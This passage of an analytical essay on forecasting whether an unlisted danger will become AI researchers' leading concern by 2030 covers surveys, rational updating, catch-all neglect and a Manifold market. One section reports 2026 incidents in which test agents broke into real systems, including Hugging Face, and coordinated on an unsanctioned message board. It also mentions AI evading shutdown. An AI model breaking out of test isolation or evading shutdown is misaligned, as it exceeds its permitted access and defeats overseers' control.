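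The outsiders worked on the subfield's mainstream topics but drew on a different literature, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

This suggests that prominent people can keep a field's priorities from changing, but the evidence concerns papers rather than opinions, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. In any case, few of today's leading AI researchers will die or retire by 2030, so newcomers will change the field mainly by outnumbering them.

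### How fast AI experts have moved

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how many AI experts have changed their forecasts. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Most of the large changes cancelled out, and the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

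Although that rise was small, the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely went from 38% to 53%. Many experts had probably considered neighbouring levels almost equally likely, so a slight adjustment changed their top choice. A ranking of AI risks could change in the same way if many experts consider two dangers almost equally serious.

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections, but they go back further. Grace and colleagues report these results:

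| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

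Experts' forecast date for human-level AI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about 14 months, during which ChatGPT came out. A forecaster in 2022 who extrapolated from the previous six years would have expected a shift of about two months over that period. The forecast date for automating occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, so extrapolation would have gotten even the direction wrong.

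Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in all three surveys, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These figures fell even though researchers had come to expect powerful AI much sooner. A forecaster therefore can't assume that shorter timelines will make researchers more worried, let alone change how they rank the dangers.

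Wording doesn't explain the 13-year shift, because Grace and colleagues used the same two versions of the question in both years. But answers to the two versions differed by more than 13 years. In 2023, researchers who were asked for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 17 years away, while those who were asked for the chance of it arriving by each of several fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

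Argument alone seems to change people's estimates very little. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fall was partly a response to outside events, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

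Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was testing whether AI systems can act autonomously, for instance by evading attempts to shut them down. The participants expected the results to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

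For both groups, another highly informative sign was whether their peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though deference could also play a part. Either way, some experts changing their minds could lead others to do the same, producing a cascade.

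Some forecasters change their views quickly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. But this is a small group that forecasts AI for a living, and it revised a date, which measurements of AI progress bear on much more directly than they bear on which danger is worst.

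### How much a rational forecaster should move

Anyone who follows the 2030 question will revise their forecast many times, and probability theory limits how much revision they should expect. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. If someone updates by the rules of probability, their expected movement equals their expected fall in uncertainty.

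Suppose someone forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Before the first toss, the forecast is 25%, so its uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16.

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

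The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

A forecaster who gives the 2030 question a 30% chance has an uncertainty of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The uncertainty will be zero once the answer is known, so the squared changes in the forecast should add up to about 0.21 on average. If the forecast moved by the same amount each month for 48 months, each change would be about 6.6 percentage points. Someone who moved by 10 points every month would reach 0.48, more than twice the expected total. One such record could be bad luck, but a forecaster who did this on question after question would be overreacting to news.

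Real forecasters do overreact. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% too much movement on average. In a large sports betting market, they found that movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after they removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

The result applies to forecasts of a yes-or-no event, such as whether a new danger will win a majority. It doesn't limit how far a danger can rise in a ranking. For example, every expert might give cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment a 20% chance, then reverse the two figures after a minor piece of news. Each forecast would move by only one percentage point, which is 0.0001 when squared, but the share of experts who put misalignment first would go from zero to 100%.

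Augenblick and Rabin also prove that there is no limit on how much someone may rationally revise an estimate of a quantity if we don't know the quantity's possible range. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange for a probability, but could be normal for a quantity that might be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The theorem also assumes a single forecaster, whereas a field's average can move when its members change.

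### Rohin Shah's forecast of 2020

In July 2020, the organisation Ought ran a contest on LessWrong about when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, posted a detailed forecast and promised to revise it after reading the comments. The contestant who best predicted his revised forecast would win $200. A second $200 prize went to a commenter chosen by lottery, with better odds for those who had done more to change his thinking.

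Shah imagined talking about safety every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. After each conversation, he would answer three questions:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one of those concerns is still unsolved, and that we shouldn't build superintelligent AGI until we solve it?

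He would then divide the number of people with a yes on all three questions by the number with a yes on the first. If 1,200 of the 2,000 did work related to AGI and 480 of those also had a yes on the other two questions, the result would be 40%. The forecast was about when this share would reach 50%. In 2020, a researcher who understood the concerns would have known about instrumental convergence, the difficulty of teaching human values to a machine, and reward gaming, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

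Shah expected opinion to change after a "warning shot", an event that made the dangers vivid, or perhaps after an excellent paper or a series of such papers and events. Influential researchers would take notice first, and the rest of the field would follow over one to ten years. He thought this could happen quickly because fairness and bias had quickly become mainstream topics. His median date for roughly human-level AI was 20 years away, and he expected a warning shot a few years before it, so his median date for a change in majority opinion was also about 20 years away.

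He then put 35% on "after 2100 or never". This combined a 10% chance that no significant warning shot would come before superintelligent AI, a 15% chance that too few researchers would respond or that agreement would take forever, and 10% for delays past 2100 and similar possibilities.

Several commenters thought Shah was far too confident that the majority didn't already exist. One of them, Jacob Pfau, went through a list of the 20 most cited AI researchers and guessed seven of the nine he considered relevant would agree with the safety concerns. He later realised he had misread the formula and lowered his estimate of current agreement to about 25–33%. Ethan Perez objected that researchers who train AI by trial and error, with rewards, were much more receptive to safety concerns than those who work on language. Among the 100 most cited language researchers, he recognised only one who was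 probably sympathetic.

Another commenter thought that emotion and social pressure would matter more than argument, and compared a possible "belief cascade" to the sudden closure of offices early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Shah replied that he had already imagined something like this, but hadn't considered that younger researchers seem more likely to share safety concerns, which is another example of the membership effect.

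| When a majority agrees | Before the comments | After the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Already in 2020 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Later, but by 2100 | about 65% | 57% |
| After 2100 or never | 35% | 40% |

The comments mainly made Shah less certain, since he raised the probability of both extremes. Perez won the prize for predicting how Shah's views would change, partly by assuming they wouldn't change much. Even Perez expected the probability of "after 2100 or never" to fall, but by less than the other contestants did.

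### Surveys and incidents since 2020

Nobody has carried out Shah's interviews, but later surveys provide evidence on parts of his test. One survey question measures agreement about a problem the computer scientist Stuart Russell described, that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. A commenter in Ought's contest reported that 39% of researchers in the first AI Impacts survey rated this at least a very important problem. By 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 54% did. The share rose by about two percentage points a year, which could reflect new researchers joining the field as well as existing ones changing their minds.

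Shah warned the commenters that researchers may call safety important without understanding the concerns, and Field's more recent survey suggests he was right to worry. Only 37% of Field's respondents had done more than hear of instrumental convergence, so most would have failed the second part of the test. The third part is harder to judge. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. These answers don't suggest that a majority favours waiting, though people can oppose a general slowdown and still want to solve a particular problem before anyone builds superintelligence.

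The first good opportunity for a cascade came with ChatGPT in November 2022 and two widely signed open letters about AI risk the following spring. Yet the share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety research rose only from 68% to 70% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after rising 19 points over the previous six years. This is only weak evidence against Shah's model, because ChatGPT was a display of ability rather than an accident, and the 2023 survey took place less than a year later, before most of the delay he allowed for had passed.

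The security incidents of 2026 are much closer to what he had in mind. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored.

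*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's own models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI used Shah's term "warning shot" for the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

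If July 2026 was the warning shot, the majority would come between mid-2027 and mid-2036 under Shah's model. If every delay from one to ten years is equally likely, there is about a 38% chance that it will come by the end of 2030. Shah also allowed for researchers not responding, which lowers the chance to about 32%. The MIT and LEAP surveys described earlier ended in November 2025 and June 2026, too soon to show any effect. The best test would be for AI Impacts to repeat its questions in 2027 or 2028.

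Even researchers who pass all three parts of Shah's test may still rank another risk above misalignment. The incidents are examples of misalignment and cyberattacks, both of which were well known in 2023. If the incidents do set off a cascade, it would probably raise the priority of an old risk, making it harder for a new one to reach first place by 2030.

### The record of forecasting opinion

People who forecast technology well can still be poor at forecasting opinion. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as their country's most important problem by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that about 0.4% had done so in late 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4. The same group predicted that AI would score 40%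 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%.

The forecasters weren't a representative sample. They came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad consequences. People who are worried about AI may expect everyone else to become worried soon, but this isn't inevitable. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff members who took part did particularly well on this question.

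Forecasters can also underestimate concern about AI. Before the 2021 round of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, researchers and members of an online forecasting platform predicted the results. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report that the median forecaster expected 24.4% of the public to support a ban on developing sentient AI, but 57.7% did. The forecasters underestimated the public's moral concern for sentient AI, but not how threatened people felt by AI.

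This opinion was much easier to predict once someone had measured it. In 2023, 61.5% supported the ban, so anyone who had repeated the 2021 figure would have missed by about four points, compared with the forecasters' error of 33. But in a supplementary survey that began weeks later, 69.5% supported it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the other questions in that survey may have affected the answers, because more of them were about risks to humans. The change of questionnaire may therefore have shifted the result more than the events of the previous two years did.

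Both of these examples are about the public, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experts and superforecasters to predict one another's answers. Its 170 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, then in mixed groups, and finally saw what other groups had said (Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). They could revise their forecasts at each stage. For some questions they also forecast what their peers would say, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy.

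The reward gave participants a reason to try, but it doesn't show that they were good at the task. Even so, anyone who had predicted that the two sides would keep disagreeing would have been right. After dozens of hours of work, the median domain expert still gave a 10.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 4%.

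Conservation scientists have a longer record of spotting new issues. In 2019, William Sutherland and his colleagues reviewed the 15 topics from their first horizon scan ten years earlier. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three hadn't emerged.

Eleven out of 15 is a respectable result, although many of the reviewers were assessing a scan they had worked on. The review also covered only the topics in the scan, so the result doesn't show how many important issues the scan missed. And the scan didn't predict which of the 15 would matter most. A similar exercise for AI could identify plausible candidates for the leading risk of 2030, but not which of them will lead.

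### A procedure for forecasting a danger's share

The safest starting point for a forecast is the last measured figure, with a written reason for every departure from it. The following example uses only invented inputs to forecast what share of researchers in 2030 will name misalignment as the main risk of AI, and whether they will be a majority.

1. **Find the latest result for the same question and a similar group.** Suppose 10% of researchers now name misalignment.
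2. **Allow for new members.** If the field doubles by 2030 and a poll of doctoral students finds that 20% of them name misalignment, the share will be 15% even if nobody changes their mind.
3. **Add ordinary changes of mind.** Panel studies suggest that these will be small. If the share among existing members rises from 10% to 12%, the total becomes 16%.
4. **Treat a cascade as a separate case.** Suppose there is a 25% chance that a striking event, perhaps one that has already happened, sets off a cascade with enough time to spread. In that case 35% of existing members and 55% of newcomers name misalignment, and the total is 45%.
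5. **Allow for error in both cases.** Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points without a cascade and 15 points with one. If the errors follow a bell curve, a majority is almost impossible without a cascade and has about a 37% chance with one. The overall chance is 25% of 37%, or about 9%.

The probability-weighted average of the two cases is a share of about 23%, which describes neither case well. Almost all of the 9% forecast comes from the cascade. Doubling the chance of a cascade would double the forecast, while raising the newcomers' share in the ordinary case from 20% to 30% would hardly change it. A forecaster should therefore spend most of their time on step 4, even though it is the hardest to estimate.

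They should also check today's forecast against the revisions they expect to make. Suppose they would put the chance of a majority at 40% if a 2028 survey showed a surge of concern about misalignment, and at 3% if it didn't. A forecast of 9% today then implies about a 16% chance of a surge. If they think that chance is 30%, their forecast today should be 14%.

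## Estimating the chance that the leading risk will be an unlisted one

A forecast for the 2030 question also needs a probability for "something else," the catch-all option that covers every danger not on the list. Past surveys are some guide to the future of misalignment or cyberattacks, but an unnamed danger has no past surveys or specialists to consult. The probabilities of all the outcomes must still add up to 100%, so a forecaster who gives the other outcomes 97% has given the catch-all 3%, perhaps without thinking about it.

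A list may omit a danger because its author forgot it or wanted to keep the list short, or because nobody has thought of it yet. The answer should be yes only if researchers had hardly considered the danger by 2023. But most of the evidence about catch-all categories concerns things that people knew about and left out.

### Unconceived alternatives

The best-known argument that such lists are incomplete comes from the philosopher Kyle Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, notes that eliminative inference, which means accepting a theory because its rivals have been ruled out, is everywhere in science. It is reliable only if the right answer is among the options scientists considered. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

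Stanford's historical evidence, as Votsis explains in a review of the book, is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that were about as well confirmed as the ones they held. One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin, who explained heredity by proposing that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He apparently never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking good alternatives too.

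Critics have replied that Darwin was only one man, and that a community may think of what any one member misses. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff examines two answers to this criticism and finds neither convincing. He also argues that Stanford hasn't shown that plausible alternatives to present and future theories are likely to exist. The criticism has some force for AI, where thousands of people have looked for dangers and MIT's researchers have collected 1,725 of them, but it is weakened by the fact that those people read the same papers and forums.

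Other philosophers reply that old theories were often partly right, and that later theories kept the parts that worked. With misalignment, researchers might similarly discard today's explanation of why AI systems pursue the wrong aims but still fear the same outcome. The leading risk would then not be new.

Stanford's argument is a good reason to put the catch-all above zero, but it doesn't show how far above. Even if an overlooked danger exists, somebody has to discover it and persuade the field within four years. A new danger also wouldn't replace the old ones the way a new theory can. A correct theory of heredity makes Darwin's particles unnecessary, but cyberattacks would be just as harmful after someone discovered a new danger. To rank first, the new danger would have to seem worse to experts than all the old ones.

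### Why people give "something else" too little

Psychologists have measured how badly people estimate the share of a catch-all category when they see only part of a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment and its results in *Facts vs. Fears*. One group of students saw six main causes and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six causes, plus the same catch-all. All the groups estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for.

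| Cause | Full tree | Short tree A | Short tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| **Consistent figure for "all other"** | **7.8%** | **46.8%** | **61.1%** |

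The consistent figure adds the missing branches to the 7.8% that the first group gave to everything else. Students who saw tree A should have raised "all other problems" sixfold, but they less than doubled it. They gave most of the missing probability to the causes their tree listed. In a follow-up, people who saw a short tree also thought that cars failed to start less often.

Expertise helped only a little. Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience gave the catch-all 21.5% when they saw tree A, but the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have received 44.1%. Across the three comparisons, people gave the catch-all between 30% and 49% of what it should have received. If a forecaster's 5% for "something else" were too low by the same proportion, the right figure would be about 10% to 17%.

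Applying that correction directly to the 2030 question would be a mistake, because the mechanics neglected ignition faults they already knew about. A trader who reads only the four examples in the market's description may likewise forget about disinformation and power centralization. Remembering them should increase the probability that an unlisted risk will rank first, but most of the increase belongs to risks that researchers already knew about in 2023. It may even reduce the chance that a new risk will rank first, since a new risk would have to outrank more known ones. The experiment also can't show how much people neglect causes that nobody has thought of, because it compared the short trees with other people's estimates rather than with repair records.

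Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the neglect. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The second explanation matters for the Manifold question because its creator decides which option a risk belongs to. If he keeps sorting risks as broadly as he did with bioterrorism, a forecaster who gives the catch-all very little probability may turn out to be right.

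Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely. In their theory, a description's support, s, is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

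A forecaster's estimate can change even when she learns nothing new about AI. Suppose "a known danger will lead" has a support of 90 for her and "a new danger will lead" has 10, so she gives the new danger a 10% chance. If she then imagines three specific new dangers, each with a support of 6, their total of 18 replaces the 10, and her estimate rises to 18 ÷ 108, or about 17%. If she instead goes through the known dangers one by one and their support rises to 135, her estimate falls to 10 ÷ 145, or about 7%. If she does both, her estimate is 18 ÷ 153, or about 12%.

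Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half estimated the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

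In another of their experiments, four groups of doctors each estimated the chance of a different outcome for the same heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164%. But when one group of medical students estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay and another the chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%. People overestimate the possibilities a question spells out, and the effect disappears when both possibilities are equally vague or equally specific.

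In the Manifold question, Yes means that the leading risk is "something completely different and very important". No brings to mind the four familiar examples, but it also covers cases where experts can't agree on a leading risk, where the question's author classes the leading risk under an old heading, or where that risk was familiar in 2023 but not on his list. Traders who consider only whether the leading risk will be old or new will overlook these cases and set the price of Yes too high.

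A forecaster should therefore raise the catch-all's probability if it is only what was left over after estimating a short list of risks, then lower the probability of a yes to account for the ways an unlisted danger could fail to qualify. Thinking in frequencies also helps, since *Support Theory* found the inconsistency weaker in judgments of frequency than in judgments of probability. It is better to ask "In how many of 100 similar fields would a new danger take first place within seven years?" than "How likely is a new danger?"

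### What safety researchers gave to "other"

People who study AI catastrophes professionally seem more willing to admit that their lists are incomplete. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that the cause was each of five scenarios, or "other scenarios".

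In one of the five, a single hostile AI system rapidly takes over the world. In another, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually push people aside. In a third, AI systems pursue easily measured goals at the expense of what people want. The other two were a war that AI helps bring about and deliberate misuse of AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other". The averages were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* concluded that no named scenario stood out. Individual researchers spread their probabilities much less evenly. Each scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the options. Their confidence in these numbers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random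 answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

Some respondents who chose "other" described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time, and people had explored the rest less thoroughly than the five on the list. The published summary leaves out the descriptions, so nobody outside the project can check whether the scenarios have since become prominent.

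Other lists from around that time suggest how varied they may have been. *The Main Sources of AI Risk*, a list on a forum for alignment researchers, was compiled because there were already so many sources of risk that it was getting hard to remember them all. One commenter proposed adding that nobody knows how to give an AI system any goal about the real world. Clarke later attempted his own classification in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), which he described as quick and not fully satisfying.

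Most of the risks that have gained attention since 2020 were already on the list in some form, even though "other" received more than any single scenario. AI-enabled coups would have counted as misuse. Gradual disempowerment overlaps heavily with the scenario about measurable goals, and the break-ins of 2026 look like early, minor versions of the scenarios about misaligned systems. Harm to AI systems is the clearest example of a risk that fits none of the five scenarios.

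The survey's 20% or 25% is too high as an estimate for a completely new danger, because "Other" included every risk the researchers knew about that wasn't among the five. The definition of a catastrophe was also unusually broad, covering disasters that humanity could have avoided by making better use of AI. One reader complained that this combined the risks of too much AI with the risks of too little. The survey also asked what would cause a catastrophe, not what researchers would worry about most in ten years.

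### Counting the worries that only one person has

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If N is the number of items in a sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ ÷ N.

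Suppose ten researchers each name their greatest worry. Four say malicious use, three say jobs, one says privacy, one says bias and one says hype. Three of these worries were named only once, so the chance that an eleventh researcher will name a new one is about 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

If we remove one of the ten answers at random, there is a three in ten chance that none of the other nine matches it, because only privacy, bias and hype appear just once. The eleventh researcher is in much the same position as the one whose answer was removed, so the chance that their answer will be new is also about three in ten.

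The arXiv survey has enough answers for a realistic attempt. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers about researchers' greatest worry into categories. The rarest category in their table, a lack of public participation, has about four answers (0.1%). No category has just one, so the formula gives zero, partly because O'Donovan and colleagues combined rare answers into broad groups. "General concerns", for example, has about 63 answers (1.7%). If 20 of those were unlike anything else in the survey, the estimate would be 20 ÷ 3,718, or 0.5%. If they had used 400 narrow categories and 150 of them had contained a single answer, the estimate would be 4%.

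Either way, this is the chance that the next person names a new worry, which is very different from the chance that a new worry comes first. If the 0.5% estimate is right, about 19 of another 3,718 researchers from the same population would name an unseen worry, and at least one almost certainly would. But to come first, a worry would have to beat malicious use, which had 10.6%, or about 394 answers. Even if all 19 named the same new worry, it would have only about a twentieth of that support. It would also fall short of the 2% needed for a place on the ballot under the rules of the rewritten question.

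The formula also assumes that the next respondents will have the same views as the previous ones. A danger that almost nobody mentions today can rank first in 2030 only if opinions change, and the formula can't predict such changes. It is more useful for judging whether an open survey has found most of the dangers researchers already have in mind.

### How often a newcomer tops a yearly ranking

A record of actual changes in first place is more relevant. The World Economic Forum has published a report on global risks since 2006. The experts and leaders it surveys rank a list of risks that its staff revise from year to year. The table shows every risk that has come first since 2012, using the ranking by likelihood up to 2021 and, after that, the ranking of risks over the next two years.

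| Leading risk | First year on top | Was it on the list five years earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe income disparity | 2012 | No |
| Interstate conflict | 2015 | Partly, as particular conflicts such as one between the US and Iran |
| Large-scale involuntary migration | 2016 | Yes, as migration |
| Extreme weather | 2017 | Yes |
| Cost-of-living crisis | 2023 | No, but inflation and food crises were |
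| Misinformation and disinformation | 2024 | No |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 2026 | No, but rivalry between states was |

Four of the seven leading risks were not on the list by name five years before. A judge who ruled out risks similar to something on the old list would probably count only two as new, income disparity and misinformation. Neither would count if "new" meant unfamiliar to experts, because people have worried about inequality for centuries and the Forum's own 2013 report included "massive digital misinformation", which later disappeared from the list.

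A common way to estimate a probability from such a small record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives 5 ÷ 9, or 56%, for a new name; 3 ÷ 9, or 33%, for a new category; and 1 ÷ 9, or 11%, for an unfamiliar danger. The last figure is high for something that has never happened in the record, but seven cases are too few to justify a much lower one without other evidence.

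The comparison with AI is loose. Wars and prices can change the ranking of global risks within months, and respondents can choose a new risk only after the Forum adds it to the list. The time horizon also matters a great deal. In the Forum's ranking for the next ten years, an environmental risk came first in every edition from 2022 to 2026, and all of those leaders were on the list five years earlier in some form. A survey that asks AI researchers about harm by 2060 would probably produce fewer surprises than one that asks about the next two years. The leading risk in AI surveys has changed once recently, from false information in 2023 to weapons and cyberattacks in 2025, and researchers had already rated the new leader in 2023.

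### Three forecasts for 2030

The chance of a yes is the product of two probabilities:

chance of yes = chance of a measured consensus on one leading risk × chance that this risk is off the baseline list, given that there is a consensus.

The words "given that there is a consensus" are necessary because the two events aren't independent. A shocking incident could create a consensus by drawing attention to a particular danger, so the second probability depends on what kind of incident is likely to create one.

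The estimates below use three readings of the question, and all their inputs are judgments. The strict reading follows the rewritten question, including its majority rule and its list of thirteen known dangers. The middle reading is a guess at how the Manifold question's creator would apply his own text and comments. The loose reading requires only first place in one prominent survey, and it lets an old idea count as new if few researchers discussed it as a separate danger in 2023.

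| Reading | Consensus | Off the list, given consensus | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 40% | 8% | 3.2% |
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 18% |

**Strict.** The earlier example with invented inputs gave misalignment a 9% chance of a majority, nearly all of it from a cascade of opinion. Adding a small chance for each of the other dangers brings the total to 12%. The 3% is well below the 11% from the Forum's record because a majority is much harder to win than first place, and because the 2026 incidents, which are the most likely to start a cascade, involve dangers on the list. A new danger would also have to pass the tests for being unfamiliar and different in substance.

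**Middle.** The author never set a threshold for consensus, so he might see a consensus if most surveys and reports agreed. They don't today, so this input is below one half. The 8% starts from the same 11% and is lower because he has read one of his categories very broadly. The reduction is small because his preprint rule could allow an idea that had few papers in 2023.

On the loose reading, the chance that some danger comes first is 90%, because one nearly always does in a survey. The other 10% allows for ties and for surveys that contradict one another. For the chance that this danger is an unlisted one, I start from the Forum's figure of 33% for a new category. There are already candidates, such as gradual disempowerment and harm to AI systems. But the dangers now at the top of the rankings have a long lead, and all of them were familiar in 2023, so 20% seems more reasonable.

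A forecaster who doesn't know which reading the author will choose can take a weighted average of the three probabilities. With weights of 30% for strict, 50% for middle and 20% for loose, the average is 0.1 + 1.6 + 3.6 percentage points, or about 5%. The loose reading contributes about two thirds of that, even though it has the smallest weight.

### Comparing the result with the market

The price on Manifold was 30% in September 2025, about six times as high. On the strict reading, the chance of any consensus is only 12%, so that price is too high however likely the agreed danger is to be new. On the middle reading, justifying the price would take a 75% chance that the danger researchers agreed on was new. Only the loose reading comes close, and that chance would still have to be 33% instead of 20%.

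Even if the market is wrong, traders may have little reason to correct it. Someone who believed the 5% figure could have bought NO shares at 0.70 mana, with an expected payout of 0.95 at the end of 2030. That is a gain of 36% over 5.3 years, or about 6% a year, which is probably less than the mana could earn elsewhere. Alternatively, traders may know something about the author's intentions, or expect him to be generous.

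Within the middle reading, the forecast depends more on the chance that the leading risk is off the list than on the chance of a consensus. The chance of a consensus could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 60%, which would put the forecast between 1.6% and 4.8%. For the chance that the leading risk is off the list, 2% and 20% are both defensible, which would put the forecast between 0.8% and 8%. The choice of reading matters far more, with forecasts ranging from 0.4% to 18% across the three readings. Raising the weight of the loose reading from 20% to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, would double the average to about 10%.

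A forecaster with limited time should therefore ask the author whether an old idea with a new name would count as completely different, and what he will do if researchers disagree. This is a better use of the time than reading about exotic dangers.

### The case for a higher figure

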